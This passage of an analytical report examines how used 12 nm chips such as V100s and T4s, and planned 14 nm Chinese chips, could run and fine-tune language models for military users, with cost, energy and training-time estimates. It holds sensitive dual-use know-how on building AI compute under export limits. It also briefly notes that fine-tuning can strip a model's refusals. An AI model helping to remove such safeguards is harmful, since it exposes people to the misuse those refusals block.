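Cao and colleagues built their cluster in 2024 entirely from used parts. The 16-gigabyte V100s cost about $200 each. The cluster, including servers and network equipment, cost $32,000, about as much as one new H100. By March 2026, a V100 that had sold for $10,000 in 2018 cost about $60 in bulk, and a copy of the cluster would have cost $22,000. A new server with eight B200s, from the Nvidia generation after the H100, cost about $600,000.

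Cao and colleagues run the V100s as a chain, with one or more whole layers of the model on each. The servers' ordinary processors transfer each V100's results in the background, so the chip can start on the next group of requests immediately. In a simple chain, it would have to stop calculating during the transfer.

The used hardware was fairly reliable. The researchers stress-tested the parts first and threw out the weak ones. Over the year they recorded 58 faults, and a reset fixed 50 of them. The other eight were dead parts: five processors, two network cards and one V100. The researchers keep about 10 per cent more chips than they need, and an army with ageing chips and no help from Nvidia could do the same.

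### How much text the V100s processed

The researchers tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each request had about 1,260 tokens of input and at most 128 of output in the reading test, and 199 tokens of input and up to 1,024 of output in the writing test. The table gives the total tokens per second for all users, with the number of chips in brackets.

| Model and test | V100 | H100 | B200 |
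|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, reading | 6,998 (4) | 29,343 (1) | 62,651 (1) |
| 8 billion parameters, writing | 254 (4) | 11,506 (1) | 26,037 (1) |
| 70 billion parameters, reading | 189 (16) | 19,885 (8) | 37,045 (8) |
| 70 billion parameters, writing | 317 (16) | 10,372 (8) | 24,695 (8) |

These counts seem to include the tokens the models read. If the reading test counted only written tokens, the four V100s would have had to calculate at more than twice their combined peak speed.

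Cao and colleagues' results for groups of 4 and 16 V100s are safer to use than their figures for the full pod of 128. Every figure for the pod is an exact multiple of the figure for 4 or 16 chips, so the researchers probably scaled them up. The paper also gives conflicting speeds for the pod with the small model. It lists 223,936 tokens per second in the reading test, which would be more than three times the speed of a B200. But it also puts the pod at only about 7.6 times the speed of four V100s, which would be around 53,000 tokens per second and slightly slower than the B200.

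With the large model, each H100 processed about 210 times as many tokens as each V100 in the reading test and 65 times as many in the writing test. The hardware explains only a small part of this gap, since an H100's rated speed is at most 8 times that of a V100. The sixteen V100s used just over 1 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed in the reading test, while the H100s used about 35 per cent.

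Small batches may explain much of the rest. A chain of four V100s can generate about 225 tokens per second with the small model if each chip handles one conversation at a time, which is close to the measured 254. After loading the weights, the four chips have 48 gigabytes of memory left, enough for about 300 conversations of the length tested. Software that used this memory could probably raise the output many times over, so the measurements are closer to a minimum for the V100 than to its limit.

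They also don't show how long each user waits. A chain of single V100s gives each user of the large model at most about 6 tokens per second.

### Electricity per million tokens

Cao and colleagues report carbon emissions rather than electricity, but one follows from the other. For the large model in the reading test, running the V100s on China's average power supply emits 985 grams of carbon dioxide per million tokens. That supply emits 584 grams per kilowatt-hour (kWh):

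985 ÷ 584 ≈ 1.7 kWh per million tokens

This includes 20 per cent extra for cooling and other overheads. However, it implies that each V100 draws only about 60 watts in every test, whatever the load. That may be right for chips that are mostly idle, but it is probably too low for busy ones, since the V100's limit is 300 watts. The table therefore includes an upper figure, which assumes that the V100s draw their full 300 watts throughout.

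| Model and test | V100, from the emissions | V100 at 300 W | H100, from the emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, reading | 0.01 kWh | 0.06 kWh | 0.005 kWh |
| 8 billion parameters, writing | 0.3 kWh | 1.6 kWh | 0.01 kWh |
| 70 billion parameters, reading | 1.7 kWh | 8.5 kWh | 0.06 kWh |
| 70 billion parameters, writing | 1.0 kWh | 5.1 kWh | 0.1 kWh |

At the American industrial price of 12 cents per kWh, electricity for the large model costs between 20 cents and a dollar per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in the reading test. Together AI, a commercial provider, charged 88 cents per million tokens for a model of the same size. So even on the worst assumption, an owner of V100s pays about as much for electricity as a Together AI customer pays for the complete service. Few military tasks are worth so little that this price would rule them out.

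The paper's best-known result comes from its reading test, where V100s cause about 4 times the carbon emissions of B200s per token with the small model and over 40 times with the large one. In the writing test, the ratios are instead about 43 for the small model and 16 for the large one. The results are therefore weak evidence that old chips suit small models better, and the ratios depend heavily on how well the software handles each test. The gap between old and new chips is likely to widen. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its newest architecture, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the B200's generation.

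The V100s' low price makes up for some of the cost of their extra electricity. Over three years at American prices, Cao and colleagues put the total cost of a million tokens from the large model in the writing test at 15 cents on V100s, 16 on H100s and 26 on B200s. In the reading test, the cost was 26 cents on V100s and 9 on H100s. The V100 totals count only the chips, which make up about a third of the pod's price. Including the rest of the pod raises them to about 21 cents for writing and 36 for reading.

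Used A100s, which are 7 nm chips, were cheaper than the 12 nm V100s in both tests, at 11 and 7 cents. A buyer who can get A100s therefore has little reason to choose V100s, but a country with only 12 nm chips could still afford to run the model.

### The fastest answer for one user

An AI agent that works through hundreds of steps needs fast answers more than high total output. Epoch AI's model of inference costs estimates the fastest speed that each chip could give one user of Llama 3 70B, with weights at 8 bits and as many chips as help:

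| Chip | Maximum speed | Chips needed | Combined power limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (12 nm) | 105 tokens per second | 102 | 31 kW |
| A100 (7 nm) | 132 | 32 | 13 kW |
| H100 (5 nm family) | 152 | 24 | 17 kW |

The V100s reach more than two thirds of the H100s' speed, although each has little more than a quarter of the bandwidth. With 102 V100s, each token takes 9.5 milliseconds, and reading the weights accounts for less than one of them. Most of the rest is spent starting calculations and exchanging results, and newer chips have the same delays.

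At the prices Epoch AI assumed, renting 102 V100s would cost about $43 an hour, slightly less than the $50 or so for 24 H100s. The drawbacks are the V100s' power use and the demands on the network, since about a hundred chips have to exchange small messages within microseconds.

Epoch AI calculated its figures with a model. It compared the model's predictions with commercial services, which it assumed used H100s, so the V100 result is less certain. The V100 result also shows that the earlier ceiling of 103 tokens per second for sixteen V100s was optimistic, because it left out most of the delays. Epoch AI finds that, across a wide range of speeds, each new Nvidia generation produces tokens about 25 per cent faster at the same cost per token and needs half as many chips.

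### Small models on single chips

Older chips compare best with newer ones when a small model serves one person. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 nm T4 with the RTX 6000 Ada, a 5 nm workstation card from 2023. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and one request at a time, the T4 took 2.2 times as long but used 20 per cent less energy. The newer card can draw 300 watts, and a single request leaves most of that card idle, whereas the T4 draws at most 70 watts.

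The advantage disappears as the number of simultaneous requests grows. With four requests at once, the T4 was 11.4 times slower on the same model, and at larger batch sizes it used up to 2.9 times as much energy. It also ran out of memory sooner. A T4 would therefore suit a translation device in a vehicle much better than a headquarters server.

*GreenLLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with the T4, the V100 and the A100. Its targets were to produce the first token within 200 milliseconds and each later one within 80, a pace about twice reading speed. With models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters, the T4 and V100, both 12 nm chips, met these targets at many request rates and tended to use less energy than the A100. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they used less energy only at low request rates.

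Shi and colleagues also tested ways to combine old and new chips. Running prefill on an A100 and decode on an older chip required a connection of more than 10 gigabits per second for the 7-billion-parameter model, even at one request per second. They also tried speculative decoding, with the small model on the old chip and the large one on the A100, which requires much less communication. By choosing the best arrangement for each load, they cut carbon emissions by up to 40.6 per cent compared with new chips alone, and still met the time limits for over 90 per cent of requests.

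Both groups used early Llama models, which are weak by today's standards. The speeds they measured are still a useful guide to newer models, because a chip takes about as long to run a good 7-billion-parameter model as a bad one of the same design. Owners of T4s have therefore gained a lot from better small models without buying new hardware.

### Chips built only to run models

A factory that started making AI chips at 12 or 14 nm today would have no reason to copy the V100. Nvidia designed it for training and scientific computing as well as running models, so circuits that a language model never uses, such as those for 64-bit arithmetic, take up part of the chip. Several companies have designed inference chips on older processes, with very different approaches to memory.

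| Chip | Process | Main memory for weights | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 28 nm | 8 GB of ordinary server memory | 34 GB/s |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 16 or 32 GB of HBM | 900 GB/s |
| IBM NorthPole | 12 nm | 224 MB on the chip | 13,000 GB/s |
| Groq's first chip | 14 nm | 230 MB on the chip | 80,000 GB/s |

Google's first TPU does arithmetic quickly for a 28 nm chip, but its memory is so slow that it could generate at most 5 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. That limit comes from Google's choice of cheap memory, not from the process node. Google designed the chip before large language models existed. Its engineers calculated in 2017 that the graphics memory of the time would have tripled the chip's arithmetic speed in practice.

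The American company Groq kept all the weights on the processor itself, in the fast memory that other chips use only for temporary storage. Its first chip reads this memory nearly 90 times as fast as a V100 reads HBM. In early 2024 an independent test measured Groq's service at 241 tokens per second for each user of Llama 2 70B, more than twice the speed of the other providers in the comparison, which mostly used much newer Nvidia chips. HotHardware reports that Nvidia has since bought Groq's technology, which suggests that the approach is also useful on newer processes.

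This speed requires many chips. At 8 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 305 of Groq's chips just to hold it, compared with five 16-gigabyte V100s. Using that many chips makes sense for a busy service with thousands of users, but it is very expensive for a single office.

IBM's NorthPole chip provides better evidence on energy use. IBM reported in 2024 that sixteen NorthPole chips ran a 3-billion-parameter language model at a total of 28,356 tokens per second, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user. The cards drew 672 watts, or about 0.007 kWh per million tokens. If energy use grew in proportion to model size and cooling added the usual 20 per cent, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 0.02 kWh per million tokens. The V100s that Cao and colleagues tested needed at least 0.3 kWh in the writing test, and the H100 needed about 0.01 kWh.

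IBM's NorthPole, a 12 nm chip, may come within a factor of two of the H100's efficiency, while the V100, also a 12 nm chip, uses at least 25 times as much energy as the H100. The comparison is rough. IBM tested its own chip, and the V100s lacked good software. NorthPole also used 4-bit arithmetic, which saves a lot of energy but can make a model less accurate unless its owner retrains it for that purpose. Still, the two chips differ by a factor of about fifteen despite being made on the same process, so the V100's energy use is a poor guide to what a new 12 nm chip would need.

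### Stacked memory on a 14 nm chip

The Chinese start-up Dongfang Suanxin is trying to get high bandwidth without HBM or hundreds of chips. It announced the DF1000, a 14 nm AI chip, in July 2026. *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company specifies 520 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 6.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The company said the chip was ready for mass production and shipments would begin by the end of the year.

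The company stacks layers of ordinary memory on top of the processor using hybrid bonding, which directly fuses tiny copper contacts on the two pieces of silicon. The contacts can sit much closer together than the solder bumps in older stacks, so more data can pass at once. According to ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* (2026), this gives ten times as many vertical connections and five times the bandwidth for the same amount of memory. All the parts come from Chinese suppliers.

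If the specifications are right, the DF1000 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 and nearly twice its memory bandwidth. It would take about twice as long as an H100 to process a long document but would write the answer faster. Arithmetic speed would become the limit at a batch of about 80 requests, compared with 295 on the H100, so the design is well suited to writing text for moderate numbers of users.

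These figures warrant caution. The DF1000's 520 TFLOPS is more than four times what the V100 gets from one of the largest dies that factories can print, so the DF1000 probably joins several pieces of silicon. The only published speed for a language model is up to 500 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B, a figure ServerNews repeats from the website Wccftech. At 8 bits per weight, the chip's bandwidth allows at most 91 tokens per second for one user, so the 500 figure must be a total for several users or several chips, or depend on a method that produces more than one token per reading of the weights.

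The energy claims are bolder. According to Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*, the company's founder, Wei Shaojun, had earlier described a processor with 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm memory that would deliver 2 TFLOPS per watt. The H100, made on a far newer process, delivers 1.4, and the T4 about 0.9. Wei gave few technical details. If the DF1000 reached 2 TFLOPS per watt, it would draw 260 watts at peak speed. At the T4's efficiency, it would draw about 560 watts, which would be a serious problem for stacked memory because the processor heats the memory above it. Tom's Hardware lists heat among the main doubts about the design, along with yield (the share of chips that work) and the lack of independent tests.

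Wei concedes part of this. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) quotes Wei as saying that stacking several layers of silicon often lowers the yield, and that limited access to advanced nodes remains the Chinese industry's basic constraint and caps its performance. Wei founded a company that sells 14 nm chips and has every reason to play down these problems, so the admission is stronger evidence than the specifications.

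The company plans two successors. ServerNews reports that the next one, the DF2000, will also be a 14 nm chip, with 1,000 TFLOPS and 15 terabytes per second. TrendForce puts its launch in the last quarter of 2026, and ServerNews puts it closer to 2027.

Other evidence suggests that stacked memory can help. In *AccelStack*, Bai, Fan and colleagues simulated chips with memory bonded on top and found them up to 2.09 times as fast as a simulated H100 at running language models. HotHardware reports that the American company d-Matrix, whose earlier chips relied on on-chip memory like Groq's, has designed a chip with up to four layers of stacked memory. Neither example shows that a 14 nm processor under the memory can stay cool enough or that factories can make the stacks cheaply.

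### Making chips instead of buying them used

A used V100 costs $60 because data centres are discarding them. A country would pay much more to make an equivalent chip. CSET estimated in 2020 that a wafer on a 16 or 12 nm process cost about $4,000. A wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the V100's, so the die alone would cost about $65 even if every die worked. Memory, packaging, testing and design would add to that.

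The used price would also rise if many buyers appeared. Cao and colleagues point out that their own success could have this effect, and an army that bought tens of thousands of used chips at once would probably soon face higher prices. The cluster is therefore good evidence of what an existing stock of V100s can do and how much it costs to run, but not of what a new supply would cost.

Memory is the other obstacle. Only a handful of companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and even Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't get enough. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but that it will have enough Chinese HBM for only about 240,000 of its best model. Smuggled and stockpiled foreign HBM is enough for roughly another 510,000 chips. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through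 2028.

About half of Huawei's chips for 2026 don't use HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably uses memory closer to the kind in phones and laptops, which Chinese factories already make in large quantities. It has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. That is slow for a modern AI chip, so Huawei sells the chip mainly for processing long inputs, where bandwidth matters less. But it is nearly twice the V100's bandwidth. This suggests that a producer without HBM could match or beat the V100 at generating text if it built a wide enough connection to ordinary memory.

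A hidden producer would have three ways to supply its chips with weights. It could try to obtain HBM, which is scarce and comes from few factories. It could divert phone or laptop memory, which is far easier to find because buyers everywhere order it in bulk. It would then have to accept lower bandwidth or acquire bonding equipment and learn to bond the memory to the processor. Or it could put all the memory on the processor, as Groq and IBM did. This avoids outside memory suppliers but needs dozens of times as many large chips for the same model, so the factory would have to process many more wafers.

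### What carries over to 28 nm

The measurements on V100s, T4s and NorthPole all come from 12 nm chips, so conclusions about 28 nm have to be calculated. The calculated results are most favourable for writing text. In the tests by Cao and colleagues with the large model, the V100s used only 1 to 2 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed. If a 28 nm chip of the same size had the same memory and half the V100's arithmetic speed, in line with its transistor count, it would probably have produced almost as much text in the writing test with the same software. With better software, it could keep up with the V100 in batches of up to about 70 requests, beyond which its lower arithmetic speed would slow it down.

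Google's first TPU is a rough guide to how well 28 nm chips could process long inputs. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations to read a 10,000-token report. The arithmetic alone would take the TPU 15 seconds at its 8-bit peak and a V100 11 seconds at its 16-bit peak. The TPU does about 1.2 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, compared with about 1.9 trillion for the T4. A 28 nm chip built for 8-bit arithmetic might therefore come fairly close to 12 nm chips at processing inputs, though its owner would have to quantise the model's intermediate results as well as its weights. Real speeds would be lower, but the size of the gap is unknown because the TPU never ran models of this kind.

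The on-chip approach works less well at 28 nm. A die of the same size holds roughly half as much fast memory as at 14 nm, so the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 600 chips at 8 bits instead of Groq's 305. NorthPole would also be less energy-efficient at 28 nm, since its efficiency depends on the 12 nm process as well as on the design.

It is harder to judge whether stacked memory would work at 28 nm. The bonding depends more on packaging equipment than on transistor size, and Chinese designers who can order only 28 nm chips have a strong incentive to try it. But a 28 nm processor gives off more heat per operation, and ordinary memory loses its data faster as it gets hotter. Designers could run the processor more slowly to keep the stack cool. This would slow text generation only a little, because the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle during that step anyway, but it would make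 processing long documents much slower.

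## Which kinds of fine-tuning can older chips handle?

Older chips can handle the less demanding kinds of fine-tuning, which are probably enough to teach a model military vocabulary and report formats. With a method called LoRA, two 12 nm V100s could adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to 100 million tokens of text in about a week. Retraining all of the model's weights would take at least 36 V100s, and reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would take half a million V100-hours or more. These figures are calculated from the chips' specifications, so real runs could take longer.

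### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids called matrices. In Llama 3 70B, a typical matrix has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million weights. LoRA adds two thin matrices, one 16 columns wide and the other 16 rows high. Their product is the same size as the original matrix, and the model adds the two together. Training changes only the thin matrices, which have 262,000 weights in total. The number 16 is the rank, and a higher rank lets the adapter (the set of extra weights) store more.

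A rank-16 adapter for the whole model has about 207 million weights, or 0.3 per cent of the total. The software usually keeps 16 bytes in memory for each weight it trains: 2 for the weight, 2 for the latest correction, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for running averages of past corrections. The adapter therefore needs about 3.3 gigabytes, the fixed weights need 140 and intermediate results need roughly 5. Five 32-gigabyte V100s can hold this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar total of 145 gigabytes.

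LoRA also saves about a third of the arithmetic. Ordinary training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and 2 of those go on working out how each weight should change. LoRA skips nearly all of that step because the original weights stay fixed, as the American AI company Thinking Machines explains in *LoRA Without Regret*. For 100 million tokens:

- Full fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP
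- LoRA: 4 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At 30 per cent of its peak, a V100 does 37.5 TFLOPS, so these jobs take roughly 300 and 200 V100-hours. Well-written software can reach that share. In 2019 Nvidia's researchers got 39 TFLOPS from a single V100 training a language model, and about 29 from each of 512 working together. To save memory, the software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which raises the totals to about 400 and 300 hours. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) also counts about a third less arithmetic for LoRA, but less arithmetic doesn't always mean a faster run.

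The adapter takes up only 0.4 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a headquarters could keep one copy of the large model in memory and give its intelligence and logistics staff separate adapters.

### LoRA on quantised weights

Since LoRA never changes the original weights, the owner can store them at 4 bits each. This reduces the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35, though the amount of arithmetic stays the same. The whole job then needs about 44 gigabytes, which fits on two 32-gigabyte V100s. QLoRA, the 2023 paper that introduced this method, reports fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte card.

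Quantisation helps most with mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1, which takes up about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits. Fine-tuning it with an adapter would need about twelve V100s. Because the model uses only 37 billion parameters per token, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly half as much as for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the chips would probably work less efficiently.

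A single 12 nm T4, with 16 gigabytes, could adapt a 7-billion-parameter model in this way if the training examples were short.

### How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning

LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning when the model has a limited amount to learn. Thinking Machines, which sells a fine-tuning service that uses LoRA, compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned just as much from each example, as long as the adapter covered all the layers. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could store, and sometimes when the software processed many examples at once. The company measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did practical tasks.

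The company's figures give a rough way to check whether an adapter is large enough. A model can store about 2 bits per weight, and a typical token of training text contains about 1 bit that the model can't already predict. A rank-16 adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model could therefore store about 400 million bits, easily enough for 100 million tokens but far too few for 10 billion.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several experiments that are less favourable to LoRA. Across more than 100 tasks with a small, older model, LoRA scored about 2 points lower on average than full fine-tuning. In a 2024 study of code and mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, adapters of rank 16 and 64 also trailed full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap when the model learned from instructions and answers, but not when it continued its pre-training. According to the review,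 some early studies that reported equal performance used the same data to pick the best version of a model and to score it, which inflates the results.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because LoRA did worst in the experiments where the model had the most to learn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts LoRA's quality at 95 to 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's and recommends it for new styles and formats, but not for deep changes in knowledge. LoRA therefore seems adequate for most military paperwork.

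LoRA's settings need more care, though. Thinking Machines found that it works best with a learning rate (the size of each correction) about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that it is more sensitive to a poorly chosen rate, so an inexperienced team might need several trial runs. *A Unified Study* also reports that models adapted with LoRA stay closer to their original knowledge. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weights in very different ways, so models with equal scores on one test may still behave differently on other material.

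### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the 16 bytes apply to the whole model:

16 × (70 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 terabytes

The weights and corrections alone would fill 35 V100s with 32 gigabytes each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives a lower minimum of 560 gigabytes, or 8 bytes per parameter, which is possible if the software stores everything at 16 bits. Storing everything at 16 bits is riskier on a V100, because its 16-bit format can lose very small corrections.

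Slow links between chips are another problem. If several groups of chips each train a copy of the model, they have to combine their corrections after every step. Those corrections take up 140 gigabytes per copy with full fine-tuning, compared with 0.4 gigabytes for the LoRA adapter.

Smaller models are much easier to fine-tune. In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues describe how their company, EdgeRunner AI, fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The model has about 21 billion parameters, so eleven V100s could just hold the data that training stores for each weight, but not the intermediate results. It uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, so if the records averaged 200 tokens, the final run's ten passes would take about 500 V100-hours. But the company made more than 40 runs, mostly of one pass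 each, so finding good settings probably took several times as much computing as the final run.

The company reports that its model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of its own military tests, but some of the ties are weak evidence. On the cyber test, the model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 when using a medium amount of reasoning, and this counted as a tie only because the test was so small (142 questions). The evidence is stronger on a broader test of 5,000 questions, where the model made about 5 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5. The company keeps the tests secret. It also mainly compares its model with GPT-5 rather than the original gpt-oss-20b, which doesn't show how much the fine-tuning helped.

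### Continued pre-training

Continued pre-training teaches a model from ordinary text, such as manuals, instead of questions and answers. It normally changes every weight, so it takes as much memory as full fine-tuning. The amount of arithmetic depends on the length of the text.

There isn't very much public military text. For *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) collected 8,119 US military documents and kept 107 million tokens after filtering. They added 10 million tokens of general text and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for one pass over the mixture. That takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 42 V100-hours, so a server with eight 32-gigabyte V100s could do it in about five hours. They then trained the model on questions and answers. If each example was 500 tokens long, this second stage would take about 490 V100-hours, about 12 times as many as the first.

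The model's score on multiple-choice questions about defence rose from 72 per cent to 79 per cent after continued pre-training and to 86 per cent after all the stages. GPT-5 scored 92 per cent. A version that skipped continued pre-training but had all the later stages reached 85 per cent, so continued pre-training on the manuals added little once the model had learned from questions and answers that also drew on them. The adapted model's score may overstate its ability, because the same automated process wrote both the test questions and the training questions, though from different passages. The defence company Hanwha Systems paid for most of the work and employs some of the researchers.

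Fully fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a larger archive, such as 10 billion tokens of intercepted messages, would take about 31,000 V100-hours, or ten days on 128 V100s if the links between them were fast enough. LoRA would be a poor substitute because an archive of that size contains far more information than a small adapter can store.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task, often 8 or 16, and a checker scores them, for instance by running the code or comparing the answer with a known solution. The software then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the process repeats.

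Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes on generating the attempts, which is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements putting this share at about 70, 85 and over 90 per cent of each round, and reports 49 to 58 per cent in its own tests, which used shorter answers. Memory bandwidth is the main limit on this stage (*SortedRL*, 2026). That suits older chips, which lag less in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

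Long attempts are harder for old chips. In the simplest arrangement, all the chips wait for the last attempt to finish before the weights change. DeepSeek at first let R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. A 70-billion-parameter model on a chain of single V100s would take about 85 minutes to write an attempt of that length, or about 11 minutes if groups of eight chips split each layer. Newer software avoids much of the waiting by starting the next attempts early, with slightly outdated weights.

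Small rounding errors also matter, because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them must calculate the same probability for each token. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that calculating the model's last layer at 32 bits raised the highest success rate the model could reach from 52 to 61 per cent. A V100 is eight times slower at 32 bits than at 16 bits. The last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model does about 7 per cent of the arithmetic, so this fix would increase the total arithmetic time by about half.

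LoRA removes much of the memory problem. Thinking Machines found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each attempt provides only about one bit of information, namely whether it succeeded, so the adapter has little to store. The company predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's training, but its own experiments used much smaller models.

Fine-tuning budgets vary widely. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained an agent that researches questions online for about $1,700. *DeepTrans* (2025) trained a translation model on sixteen Nvidia H20s, half of which ran another model to judge the translations. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, a recent Nvidia chip. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 and R1-Zero together took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Renting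 that much time would cost $294,000.

The table gives these budgets converted to V100-hours. One end of each range comes from comparing the chips' memory bandwidth, and the other from comparing their arithmetic speed.

| Project | Reported chip time | V100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent (*DEEPRUBRIC*) | 750 A100-hours | 1,700–1,900 |
| Translation model (*DeepTrans*) | 2,000 H20-hours | 2,400–8,900 |
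| R1 and R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 147,000 H800-hours | 0.5–1.2 million |
| 8-billion-parameter mathematics model (Khatri and colleagues) | 100,000 GB200-hours | 0.9–2 million |

These conversions assume that V100s run as close to their limits as newer chips do. In the writing test by Cao and colleagues, each H100 processed 65 times as many tokens as each V100. At that ratio, R1's training would take nearly 10 million V100-hours. DeepSeek also changed all of R1's weights. Doing that on V100s would take about 11 terabytes of memory, or 336 chips, not counting the memory needed to generate attempts.

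A smaller budget can still bring most of the benefit. Khatri and colleagues fit the success rate R to a curve that levels off as computing C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling on that rate, M is the amount of computing that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times M brings 91 per cent of the possible gain, and a tenth of that budget still brings 50 per cent. Better scoring of attempts also reduces the computing needed. *DEEPRUBRIC* used about a thirteenth of the chip time of an earlier research agent.

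### What adaptation adds for military users

Adaptation can teach a model specialist terms, fixed report formats and new kinds of sensor data. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) adapted a 300-million-parameter image model to images that are probably from synthetic aperture sonar (SAS), which navies use to look for mines. On a scale from 0 to 1, LoRA scored 0.68 and full fine-tuning scored 0.70, a difference well within the random variation between runs. Full fine-tuning of a model this small needs about 5 gigabytes of memory, plus space for intermediate results, so one T4 or V100 would be enough.

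Fine-tuning can also teach models to use software tools. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plan trips with up to 60 tool calls, using about 1,200 worked examples and then reinforcement learning on 1,000 artificial tasks with sixteen A100s. An army could probably teach a model to query a supply database in the same way, but it would have to build realistic practice tasks and a reliable way to check the results, which may be harder than getting the chips.

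Fine-tuning on specialist material adds little general ability. Park and colleagues' model averaged 64.0 on general tests before fine-tuning and 64.7 after, while GPT-5 scored 82.4. FitzGerald and colleagues also found almost no change on general tests.

Reinforcement learning can do more, at least where a checker can recognise a correct answer. It raised R1-Zero's score in an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But R1-Zero began as a very large and capable model, and the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If every attempt at a task fails, all the attempts get the same score, and the software has no better one to reinforce. Khatri and colleagues also found that larger models level off at higher performance. A weak model can therefore improve at tasks it sometimes completes, but it learns almost nothing from practising tasks far beyond its ability.

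A military may not need to train a model to answer factual questions. When Park and colleagues let a Qwen3 model they had not fine-tuned look up passages in the documents, its multiple-choice score rose from 77 to 81 per cent, though each answer took about 4 seconds instead of 0.4. The model can also use new documents as soon as someone adds them, without another training run.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

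### From easy to impractical

Not every older chip can fine-tune models. Google's first TPU, at 28 nm, and IBM's NorthPole, at 12 nm, do their main arithmetic in whole numbers of 8 bits or fewer, which is too coarse for ordinary training. A country that built only chips of this kind would need different chips for fine-tuning.

The ranking below is for V100s, which are 12 nm chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each. The times for fine-tuning and continued pre-training assume the chips run at 30 per cent of peak speed, and the longer times include recalculating intermediate results.

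| Adaptation | V100s | Time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 1 | 1–2 days | Easy |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights, 70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 2 | 4–7 days | Easy |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights, same model and text | 8 | 1–2 days | Easy |
| Full fine-tuning or continued pre-training, 8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 8 | 4–6 hours | Manageable |
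| Reinforcement learning on the scale of *DEEPRUBRIC* | 8 | 9–10 days at best | Manageable |
| Full fine-tuning, 70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 40 | 8–10 hours | Hard |
| Continued pre-training, 70 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 128 | 10–14 days | Hard |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1 | 1,000 | 3 weeks to 13 months | Impractical |

A state with thousands of V100s might manage a run like R1's, but it would have little reason to repeat R1's own run, since anyone can download the finished model.

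## How much military work could a stock of older chips do?

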